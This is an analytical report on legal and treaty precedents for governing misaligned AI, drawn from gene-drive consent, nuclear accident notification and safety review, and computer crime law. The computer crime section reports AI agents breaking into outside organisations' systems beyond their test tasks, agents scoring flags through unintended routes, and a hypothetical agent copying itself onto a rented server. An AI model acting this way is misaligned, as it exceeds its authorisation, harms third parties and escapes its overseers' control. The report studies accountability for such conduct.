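Outside the treaty system, the closest thing to a world vote on the subject took place in October 2025, at the Abu Dhabi congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Its members include governments, conservation groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. They adopted a policy on synthetic biology in conservation that neither endorses nor rejects the technology and calls for precaution and case-by-case assessment. They also narrowly rejected a motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species.

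An IUCN motion needs separate majorities among the governments and the other members, so neither group can pass one alone. The votes are not binding, and they concerned conservation, where far fewer human lives depend on a project's success than in malaria control. But they show that a moratorium has wide support among people who work to protect wild species, so it would be wrong to treat its supporters as a fringe.

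### Burkina Faso changes its mind

Target Malaria had gone furthest in Burkina Faso. On 11 August 2025, with the approval of the national authorities, the project released a second type of modified mosquito in the village of Souroukoudingan. The released mosquitoes were males that had mostly male offspring. They carried no gene drive, so the modification would fade out over some generations. One week later officials sealed the project's mosquito facilities. On 22 August the government ordered an end to all of the project's activities in the country and the destruction of its samples.

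Local opponents had campaigned against the project for years, objecting to ecological risks that nobody could rule out and to foreign funders, above all the Gates Foundation, having so much influence over an experiment on African land. Supporters could reply that Burkinabè scientists ran the work, that the country's own regulator had approved it, and that malaria had killed roughly 16,000 people there in 2023. Much of the online material attacking the project was false. But a government doesn't need good reasons to withdraw consent, and the military government that took power in 2022 had made national sovereignty its main theme.

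The government changed its mind eleven days after the release, and for the question of consent, this timing matters more than its motives. It could do so with little consequence because these mosquitoes were going to die out. With a self-sustaining drive, eleven days might already have been too late. A state that agrees to such a drive is also deciding for later governments, and any scheme that relies on national consent has to assume that one of them may want to withdraw it.

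### Tanzania and the African rules

Research has continued in Tanzania, where scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute and the National Institute for Medical Research, working with Imperial College London, built a gene-drive mosquito in a secure laboratory. The mosquito makes two small proteins that slow the malaria parasite's development inside it. In results published in December 2025, the modification worked against parasites taken from infected Tanzanian children. This test was important because laboratory strains can differ from those in circulation.

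The team has considered an island in Lake Victoria for a first field trial. An island would limit the spread, but Tanzania shares the lake with Uganda and Kenya, and mosquitoes travel on boats. Under the Protocol, Tanzania could approve a trial without either neighbour's consent, but it would be wise to ask for it anyway. The team's mosquito carries a split drive, so the effects of a mistake would fade, and the three governments could practise deciding together at fairly low risk.

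No African body appears to have the power to approve a gene drive release on behalf of every country it would affect. The African Union has a non-binding model biosafety law, and its development agency has supported gene drive research for malaria since 2018. *Malaria control*, the SciDev.Net explainer, still treats control over the risks, rules and use of gene drives in Africa as an open question.

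West Africa has come closest to a regional system. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a common biosafety regulation in 2020, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the bloc in January 2025. An ECOWAS approval would no longer bind them, although a mosquito released in northern Ghana could still reach Burkina Faso.

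## What do the nuclear safety conventions require of states?

The nuclear safety conventions require states to warn one another of accidents that may cross a border, to license and inspect their power plants through an independent regulator, and to answer other governments' questions about their plants' safety in a review every three years. The conventions carry no penalties. Every country that runs a nuclear power plant except Iran has joined the main safety treaty, whereas several of the largest growers of genetically modified crops stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol. But the reviews did not correct the weaknesses that led to the Fukushima disaster.

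Nuclear safety law is separate from non-proliferation law, and it is the closer precedent for misaligned AI because it deals with accidents rather than deliberate cheating by governments. Under non-proliferation treaties, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, check that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from civil plants to weapons. The IAEA also works on safety, but its safety standards are voluntary and its safety experts visit only by invitation.

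### The alarm at Forsmark

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On Monday morning, workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation monitor. UPI (1986) reported that day that the authorities had evacuated 600 employees. Experts could explain the alarm only when readings came in from other parts of Sweden.

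Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that early measurements pointed to a reactor accident, not a bomb. Calculations of where the air had come from pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, and suspicion fell first on a Lithuanian plant much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl. Sweden already had the instruments because it had run about 25 stations since the late 1950s to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests.

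Moscow admitted the accident that evening. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later said officials had not understood the accident's scale or realised that contamination would leave the country. The Soviet Union had helped draft the voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents that the IAEA published in 1984. When a reporter asked what a treaty would have changed, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

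Governments then moved unusually fast. Experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions between 21 July and 15 August, one on early notification and one on assistance. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the notification treaty came into force a month later. Blix called it "the common denominator that was achievable today."

### What a state must report, and what it may judge for itself

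Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), the duty to notify arises when an accident meets three conditions:

- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed an international border or may cross one.
- It could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state.

The duty covers any reactor "wherever located", including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste stores, transport and the power supplies of satellites. It does not cover nuclear weapons.

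The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send the data those states need to protect themselves, such as the cause, the make-up and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and any protective steps taken or planned. It only has to report what it knows at the time, so it can't delay because its investigation is unfinished, and it must keep sending updates. The IAEA passes the warning on. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

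The convention sets no radiation level for "safety significance" and no number of hours for "forthwith". As with escapes under the Cartagena Protocol, the government with the most to lose from a warning is the first to decide whether it must give one. Shcherbina's excuse shows how much this matters, because a government that sincerely believed the contamination would stay within its borders would have had no duty to report it.

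The drafting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) shows that Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted a state to give notice whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. This would have been a better trigger, because an evacuation is much easier to verify than a judgment about significance. Soviet authorities evacuated the town of Pripyat, near Chernobyl, on 27 April, so this rule would have required them to give notice before the Forsmark alarm. Some experts replied that the proposal exceeded their mandate, and it failed. Italy objected that the accident state would itself judge whether the border and significance conditions were met, and refused to join the consensus on that article.

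States also disagreed about whether to include weapons. Iran proposed including them, and the United States objected on national security grounds. Under the compromise, states "may" report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. A party that believes another has broken the convention can eventually take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of this when it joins.

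### A release that nobody reported

The notification convention has 133 parties, including four international organisations (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020), but wide membership does not guarantee warnings. In late September and early October 2017, instruments in several European countries detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, but no government had announced a release.

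Researchers traced the 2017 plume of radioactive ruthenium largely with data from Romania, where several dozen stations took readings several times a day, while most other European sites took them weekly. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* describes a short-lived plume that crossed Romania from east to west. Four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, had recorded high concentrations of ruthenium in the last week of September. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has always maintained that no incident took place at Mayak or any other Russian nuclear facility.

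Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release because too little reached other countries to affect anyone's safety. Neighbours with good instruments could work out roughly where and when the release had happened, but they could not make Russia explain it.

### Help that a state has to request

The other 1986 treaty lets a state ask for emergency aid whether or not the accident began on its territory (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 2019). Each state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Nobody may send a team uninvited, and the requesting state directs the work on its own territory.

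Most of the Assistance Convention removes practical obstacles to helping another state. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend. The requesting state normally gives foreign helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work, deals with claims against them, and compensates them for injuries. It also reimburses the assisting state's costs unless that state offers help free of charge. States can opt out of the rules on immunity and claims.

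A state can also choose not to invoke the treaty. Japan never invoked it after Fukushima, according to an IAEA expert report described in *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, although it accepted help directly from other countries, including the United States. Neither treaty determines who pays for the damage, which is covered by separate nuclear liability law.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

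The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) aims to prevent accidents. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, so Mayak, research reactors and warships fall outside it. Each party must ban operating a plant without a licence, inspect plants, and be able to suspend or revoke licences.

The party must give these tasks to a regulator with enough authority, money and staff. It must also keep that regulator effectively separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy, because officials whose success depends on running more reactors have a reason to overlook faults in them.

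"Prime responsibility" for safety stays with the licence holder, usually the company that runs the plant, so the company can't excuse a dangerous design by pointing to the government's approval. The licence holder must also report significant incidents to the regulator and have procedures for dealing with accidents.

The state must ensure that a plant's safety is assessed before construction, before it starts up and throughout its life, and that the assessment is updated when operating experience or new information calls for it. If an old plant falls short, the state must ensure that all "reasonably practicable" improvements are made urgently. If the plant can't reach the required level, the state should plan to close it, but may consider energy supply and economic effects when setting the date.

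A state planning a new plant must consult neighbours that an accident would be likely to affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment. These neighbours cannot veto the plant, just as a country's neighbours cannot veto its release of a gene drive.

### Why the treaty has no penalties

Most of these duties require a state to take "the appropriate steps", and the preamble commits the parties to principles rather than "detailed safety standards". The treaty therefore requires a state to study the hazards of a coastal site but doesn't set the height of its seawall. No court or inspector enforces the treaty, and parties that disagree about its meaning consult each other at a meeting.

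The preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety calls it an "incentive Convention". States have an incentive to comply because they will have to defend their records to other countries' experts, who may also have useful advice. This design follows partly from the principle that each state is responsible for the plants under its jurisdiction. It also suited the politics of the early 1990s, when Chernobyl-type reactors were still running in Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania. A treaty with penalties would probably have kept out the countries whose plants most worried their neighbours.

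The negotiators also required 22 ratifications before the treaty could take effect, 17 of them from states with at least one working reactor. It came into force in October 1996.

### How the reviews work

Every three years, each party writes a report on how it has carried out its duties, and the others read it and send questions. For the April 2026 meeting in Vienna, reports were due on 1 September 2025, questions on 15 December and answers on 16 March. The parties then split into seven groups, each with a mix of countries that have large, small or no nuclear programmes. Each party presented its report to its group, took more questions and received a written review.

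The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the participation figures.

| Step in the 2026 review | Parties, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| Submitted a national report | 85 |
| Submitted it on time | 74 |
| Sent any written questions or comments | 65 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Had put their report on the IAEA's public website by the time of the meeting | 12 |

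None of the 13 parties that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, so these figures are less worrying than they look. Attendance was also slightly better than in April 2011, when 61 of 72 parties came, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Convention Meeting Commits to Learn Lessons from Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2011). The parties asked 5,481 written questions in the 2026 round and received timely answers to about 96%. Some gaps are more serious. Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, didn't answer the written questions it received. China's report was late, and Mexico, which has two working reactors, asked no questions.

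The treaty allows at most three years between review meetings, but the parties postponed the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and merged it with the next one, so six years passed between the 2017 and 2023 meetings.

### How candid are they?

The treaty keeps the review debates confidential. This may encourage experts to admit problems, but it also keeps the public from seeing which criticisms a government dismissed. Each review group agrees on its country reviews by consensus. The country under review belongs to the group, so it presumably has to accept the wording. The 2026 groups recorded 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. None of these categories is a finding that a state has broken the treaty.

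Governments can publicise praise from the Convention on Nuclear Safety's reviews. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI (2026), announced that the country had received four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical expertise. VATESI's *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* reported that all the participants agreed Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations. The parties noticed that different groups used different standards despite checklists meant to prevent this, which makes such verdicts hard to compare. They also conceded that a relatively high number of countries had only partly met their review duties, a problem that the presidents of earlier meetings had raised too.

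The need for consensus also shows in how the summary describes the war in Ukraine. It records that "one Contracting Party" could only partly ensure nuclear safety because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The UK government is more direct in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), which blames Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant for preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. Russia is also a party and took part in the same meeting.

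### What Fukushima revealed

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake caused a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The operating reactors had shut down safely after the earthquake, but the water disabled nearly all the backup power, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, compared Japan's conduct with the treaty's articles and concluded that Japan had failed to comply.

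The plant's original licence assumed a wave of 3.1 metres, which later assessments raised to 5.7. Its operator, TEPCO, then concluded that the plant should be able to withstand a wave of more than 15 metres, but didn't improve the defences. The Japanese regulator received TEPCO's tsunami results in 2009 and again in March 2011 without giving the company specific instructions. That regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the rule on separating regulation from promotion.

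Japan had nevertheless declared itself compliant with the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). Its 2010 report to the other parties stated that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS" (Hibbs, 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*).

Foreign reviewers would have struggled to discover TEPCO's unpublished calculations from a national report. But the regulator was publicly known to be part of the ministry, and questions from other governments had not changed that. Japan created a more independent regulator only in 2012, after the accident.

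Japan's warnings to its neighbours were also poor. When it released contaminated water into the sea in April 2011, it sent notice several minutes after the release had begun. The embassies of China, South Korea and Russia learned of the likely impact two days later. Čavoški says this may have broken the 1986 duty to notify "forthwith". Part of the reason was that the regulator's international office lacked staff in the emergency centre.

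### The amendment that became a declaration

Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment that would require new and existing reactors to meet specific safety targets. Its main aim was to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time.

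Few governments objected to this for new reactors, but they disagreed about old ones. European regulators had for years made plant owners upgrade continually, at a cost that regulated electricity markets could absorb. American regulators relied more on cheaper measures that they and the industry considered effective, and American experts feared that the amendment would force many older plants to close. According to Hibbs, reactor makers also lobbied their governments, because their designs met safety targets in different ways and each feared a rule that would favour a competitor.

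The amendment would have been hard to pass in any case. Without consensus, two-thirds of the parties had to vote for it and three-quarters then had to ratify it, which meant 52 votes and 58 ratifications from the 77 parties of the time. An amendment would have bound only the countries that accepted it, so the United States could have stayed out. But its older plants would then have fallen short of a published international standard, which would probably have been awkward to defend at home.

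In February 2015 the parties dropped the amendment and adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It applies the Swiss aim directly to new plants. Owners of existing plants are to carry out regular safety assessments and make improvements towards the same aim where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable". France's regulator regretted that the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations. The parties reaffirmed their commitment to the declaration's principles at the 2023 meeting. In 2026 they recalled this and, again assessing themselves, added that their national reports confirmed continued alignment with the principles.

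### Did peer review raise standards?

Supporters can point out that a review forces officials to examine their own system, answer foreign specialists in writing, and explain three years later what they did about earlier challenges. When many countries raise the same concern, the government has a strong hint that something needs to change. The reviews also put countries new to nuclear power in contact with experienced regulators before their first plant opens. Hibbs thinks that the treaty may well have raised countries' aspirations and contributed to a higher standard worldwide, but that nobody can really quantify this.

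Critics answer that the treaty failed in the case where it was most needed. Čavoški judges its monitoring ineffective and recommends a stronger system. Governments write their own reports, nobody inspects plants to check them, and states lose little by ignoring criticism. The clearest safety improvements Hibbs describes are Europe's continual upgrades, which came from national regulators with power over plant owners.

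Accident statistics can't show whether the treaty made reactors safer. Before it took effect, the world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 8,000 years of operation, with two famous core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They have since added about 13,000 years, with one such accident, at Fukushima. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 3.3 (2 × 13,000/8,000). But if accidents happen independently, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no more than one. Better reactor designs and stricter national rules could also explain any real improvement.

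Peer review probably helps governments that already want safer plants, by giving their regulators advice and an argument for more money and staff. Japan's case suggests that it has little effect when a government and its nuclear industry don't want to look for problems. The failed amendment shows that governments resist standards that could close plants.

### What made these duties workable

Belgium suggested that the 1986 conventions could serve as a model for other dangerous sectors, such as the chemical industry, according to the IAEA's record of the session where its members met to adopt them. How well the conventions would transfer depends on several features of nuclear power that nuclear lawyers could take for granted.

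The Convention covers few sites. The world had about 390 operating power reactors in 1986 and has a little over 400 now. All of them are large, expensive and nearly impossible to hide. Only 37 of the Convention's 98 parties have plants, counting those under construction or permanently shut down. A few hundred specialists can therefore review the whole industry in two weeks.

Each plant has a licensed operator, so the regulator knows whom to question and whose licence to withdraw. This oversight is hard to carry out when the state doesn't control the plant. Ukraine still has a regulator and a safety law, but neither works properly at Zaporizhzhia, which the Russian army controls.

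Neighbouring countries can find evidence of a radiation release without relying on the accident state's honesty. Instruments can detect amounts far too small to hurt anyone, the mix of substances helps to identify the source, and weather records show where it came from. A government that stays silent has to expect that others will find out, as Sweden did within three days of the Chernobyl accident. An AI agent that copies itself onto a rented server releases nothing that neighbouring countries could detect in this way.

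Engineers also had decades of experience with reactors. The Convention requires reactor technology to be "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis", which is reasonable when designs change slowly and operators share fault records. By 1994 regulators broadly agreed on how a reactor core overheats and which barriers should then contain the radiation. Without that knowledge, a duty to assess safety throughout a plant's life would have been much weaker, because nobody would have known what a good assessment should include.

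## When is releasing a self-spreading program a crime?

Releasing a self-spreading program is a crime in most countries if the person releasing it intends it to enter other people's computers without permission. In the United States, this can be a crime even if they meant no harm and tried to prevent any. But if the program breaks in without anyone intending it to, there is probably no computer crime, however careless its makers were. Courts can also let the police delete harmful programs from other people's computers. Deleting them doesn't require catching a culprit, so it may be more useful against misaligned AI than punishment.

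### The Morris worm

The leading judgment on self-spreading programs is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Robert Tappan Morris's conviction for releasing a worm onto the early internet. Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released it in November 1988 to show how poor the network's security was. The worm entered computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using trusted links between machines, and guessing passwords.

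Morris didn't want the worm to crash anything, since a crash would draw attention. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there and normally moved on if it was. A defender could have exploited this by making a clean computer report that it was infected, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

That rule defeated Morris's precautions. He had relied on shutdowns, which typically happened every week or two, to limit the number of copies. Suppose every machine on a network already has the worm, and each copy checks k machines before a shutdown ends it. Each copy then makes an average of k/7 new ones, so R, the number of new copies per copy, is above 1 whenever k is more than seven. A copy that made only one check an hour would make 168 checks in a week, giving an R of 24.

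Extra copies of the worm overloaded the machines, and many crashed. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. The trial court sentenced Morris to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and fined him $10,050.

### Intent to enter, but not to damage

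Morris was the defendant in an early test of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The version then in force punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents its use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access.

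The Second Circuit disagreed, largely because Congress had changed the law's wording in 1986. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before only the access. The judges admitted that some of the legislative record supported the opposite reading, including a House committee's description of the crime as "malicious damage". The wording made this a fairly close question, but the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr cites a 1996 ruling in which a different appeals court rejected the same argument about a later version of the law.

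Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at three universities and anyone on the network could send email. The judges replied that he had exploited a hole in the email program to get into other people's computers, rather than using the program to send or read mail. This reasoning would probably cover an AI agent that has permission to use a shared service and exploits a flaw in it to escape.

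Another part of the judgment helps AI developers. The court said Congress had chosen the stricter word "intentionally" to spare people whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless".

### What prosecutors have to prove now

Congress has since split the crime into three, based on the defendant's state of mind, in section 1030(a)(5) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes similar distinctions. The table gives maximum prison terms for a first offence.

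| Offence | State of mind about the entry or act | State of mind about the damage | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, intentional damage | Knowingly sends a program or command | Intends it | 10 years |
| US, reckless damage | Intends to enter without authorization | Reckless | 5 years |
| US, damage and loss | Intends to enter without authorization | None needed | 1 year |
| UK section 1, access | Intends access and knows it is unauthorised | No damage needed | 2 years |
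| UK section 3, impairment | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intends it or is reckless | 10 years |
| UK section 3ZA, serious damage | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intends it or is reckless | 14 years |

The ten-year and five-year American terms apply only if the crime causes certain kinds of harm, such as $5,000 of loss within a year or damage to ten or more computers. The worst cases can bring life imprisonment in both countries. In the US, this includes intentionally damaging a computer and recklessly causing a death, and in the UK it includes creating a significant risk of serious damage to national security.

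Morris would be guilty today of the least serious American offence at a minimum, because he meant the worm to enter computers and it caused damage and loss. A prosecutor would probably charge him with reckless damage, because he had understood that multiple copies could crash a computer and released the worm with a limit on copies that he had apparently not tested well enough.

The treaties set a minimum that countries can exceed. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access, damage to data and serious interference with computer systems "when committed intentionally". Its *Explanatory Report* confirms that every offence in the treaty requires intent, but leaves each country to decide what "intentionally" means. So parties may punish recklessness, as Britain does for damage, but the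 treaty doesn't require it.

The UN General Assembly adopted a newer treaty in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and will stay open until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's crime agency. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, not including the United States. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

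The UN treaty follows Budapest in requiring intent for its main hacking offences, and lets countries narrow them further. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish unauthorised access only if the intruder got past security measures and did so to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. Even Morris might have had a defence under that standard. A UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate a protocol that could in principle add new crimes to the treaty. Propp fears that Russia, which started the treaty project, would use a protocol to extend control over information.

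### A worm that repaired computers

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Somebody then released Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. In Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, a manager at the security firm Symantec said Welchia was swamping company networks with traffic and keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Welchia also temporarily crippled the computers that the US State Department used to screen visa applicants, according to Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*.

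There was a case for releasing Welchia, a worm that tried to install the patch against Blaster. Machines without the patch exposed everyone else to Blaster, and a worm could reach them faster than any appeal to their owners. But nobody had tested Welchia on the owners' networks, and the owners had no chance to refuse it.

Good motives would not protect the worm's author under the laws in the table. The author meant the worm to enter the computers and must have known that their owners hadn't agreed. The U.S. Code defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a system, so a severe slowdown is enough, even though the State Department said that its system wasn't damaged. The author also planned a brief interruption, since the worm restarted the machines. British law covers temporary impairment too. Good motives might earn a lighter sentence, but it's hard to see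 how they could lead to an acquittal.

### A program that escapes a laboratory

Suppose a researcher releases a worm on an isolated test network, and it gets onto the internet through a cable that someone forgot to unplug. Because the researcher never meant it to enter an outside computer, the two American offences that require an intentional break-in don't apply, and neither does the offence of intentional damage. It also matters in Britain that the researcher did not know any act was unauthorised. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the official guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that "mere recklessness is not sufficient" for unauthorised access.

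So the researcher would probably avoid conviction even if a colleague had warned that the network leaked. Biosafety law can be stricter. A British laboratory that breaks the containment rules for modified organisms commits an offence even if nobody meant the organism to escape.

A researcher who releases a worm by accident may become criminally liable after discovering that it is loose. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in England fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created a danger by accident and then done nothing about it after he noticed. A court might apply the same reasoning to a researcher who knowingly leaves an escaped worm running. That would be a new use of the rule, and it would not cover the period before the discovery, when a fast worm would do most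 of its spreading.

### An agent that nobody told to break in

Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the production systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would certainly have committed a crime. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the intruder is an autonomous agent. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, law firms were telling clients in August that no court had considered how to determine intent in such a case.

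The closest case involved Perplexity, an AI company that offered an agent to help people shop on Amazon. Amazon objected. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) described the basic issue as whether Perplexity had committed a federal hacking crime. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed. But the dispute was about permission, and users had sent the agent to Amazon on purpose, so the case gives little guidance on an agent that goes somewhere nobody sent it.

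The agents themselves can't be defendants under present law, and a court couldn't usefully imprison a program or fine one that owns nothing. A lawyer might argue otherwise, because the CFAA defines a "person" to include any "legal or other entity" and the agents in the July case identified the attack as outside their task.

The staff who ran the test intended the agents to hack only the test targets. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. That rule wouldn't apply here, because hacking one's own test machines is legal, so the staff had no guilty intention to transfer.

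A person who tells an agent to fetch a rival's files "by any means" has a much weaker defense. If they know the agent can only succeed by breaking in, they intend the break-in, just as Morris did.

In English law, a developer who launches many agents might be found to intend a break-in even if each agent is unlikely to commit one. A jury may find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew it. Suppose a developer knows that one agent in a thousand breaks into an outside computer, and launches 10,000 of them. If the agents behave independently, the chance that at least one breaks in is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. The British Act doesn't require intent to access a particular computer, so the developer wouldn't need to know which one would be broken into. This argument is untested, and it depends on the developer knowing the rate. It would be weaker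 in the United States, where Congress removed "knowingly" from the offence of unauthorised access to narrow the crime.

### Why recklessness isn't enough

A prosecutor would find it easier to show that OpenAI's staff were reckless. They had noticed suspicious activity in June and let the test continue. The blogger seldo says in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that there was also a published warning. The paper introducing the test, which had co-authors from OpenAI, came out on 11 May and described agents looking for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the hidden codes that prove a successful attack, but 90 didn't count because it had got in by another route. Finding a different flaw is much less alarming than attacking another company, so the paper is fairly weak evidence that anyone foresaw July's events, and the suspicious activity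 in June is stronger evidence.

American and British law make recklessness relevant only to the damage. A prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intended to break in or knew that their actions were unauthorised. Recklessness about whether an agent will break in at all is not enough for any of the offences in the table.

Prosecuting the company instead of its staff doesn't solve this problem. Corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, which was published before the July intrusion. American courts have occasionally let a jury combine what different employees knew, but this combined knowledge doesn't easily establish an intention that none of them had.

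Lawyers could also treat the agent as an employee and hold the company responsible for what it did in the course of its work. The company would then be guilty of a crime without any human fault, and a legal fiction is a weak basis for that. The prosecutor might also have to show that the agents were acting for OpenAI's benefit, even though they were trying to get a passing score.

The Budapest Convention comes closest to a solution. Article 12 requires member countries to make a company liable if poor supervision by its leaders made a computer crime possible, which is almost the complaint against OpenAI. But the article covers only crimes committed for the company's benefit by "a natural person acting under its authority", so it doesn't cover poor supervision of a program.

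### A possible crime of reckless release

The London law firm Mishcon de Reya has described a potential gap in the law. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the firm asks whether, and in what circumstances, it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm".

Parliament could start from section 3ZA, which already covers a person who "creates a significant risk of" serious damage, even if the damage never happens. Parliament would have to remove the requirement that the person knew the act was unauthorised. A prosecutor would then need to show that the defendant ran an agent while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it would enter other people's computers. The amended offence would cover a manager who had seen agents get out of a test environment and restarted the test without fixing the environment. It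 would not cover the researcher with the forgotten cable, unless the researcher knew that agents could get out of the network.

The main objection to making reckless release a crime is that it could punish the developers who look hardest for danger. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and companies become aware of risks by testing. A firm that never tested its agents could truthfully say it didn't know of the risk. Lawmakers could avoid this by punishing negligence, which only requires that a reasonable developer would have known. But many lawyers dislike imprisoning people for risks they weren't aware of, and it's not yet clear what a reasonable developer of AI agents does.

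It would be easier to justify a narrower crime of leaving an agent running after learning that it had broken into a system, because it is clear what a responsible person should do at that point. This crime would not address intrusions that the developer learns about from the victim, as OpenAI did.

### Deleting code from other people's computers

Convicting Morris didn't remove any copies of his worm. To remove such programs, governments have developed a separate power that lets police act directly on infected machines with a court's permission.

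American authorities first used substitute control servers on a large scale in April 2011, against Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords and had infected around two million computers over nearly a decade. The Justice Department obtained a court order to replace the criminals' control servers with its own. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the new server, the server sent the program a command to stop. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. The FBI deleted the program only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

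Ten years later officials went further. Hackers had broken into thousands of servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind "web shells", small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter the affected servers through the remaining web shells, copy those web shells as evidence and delete them, without asking the owners first. The FBI didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in, so an owner who did nothing could be attacked again.

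The PlugX operation is the most relevant to AI because nobody was controlling the program anymore. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop this version, which spread through USB drives and infected thousands of Windows computers. The hackers eventually abandoned a server that controlled it, but the worm kept infecting new machines, which kept trying to contact that server. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's address for $7 and also found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself.

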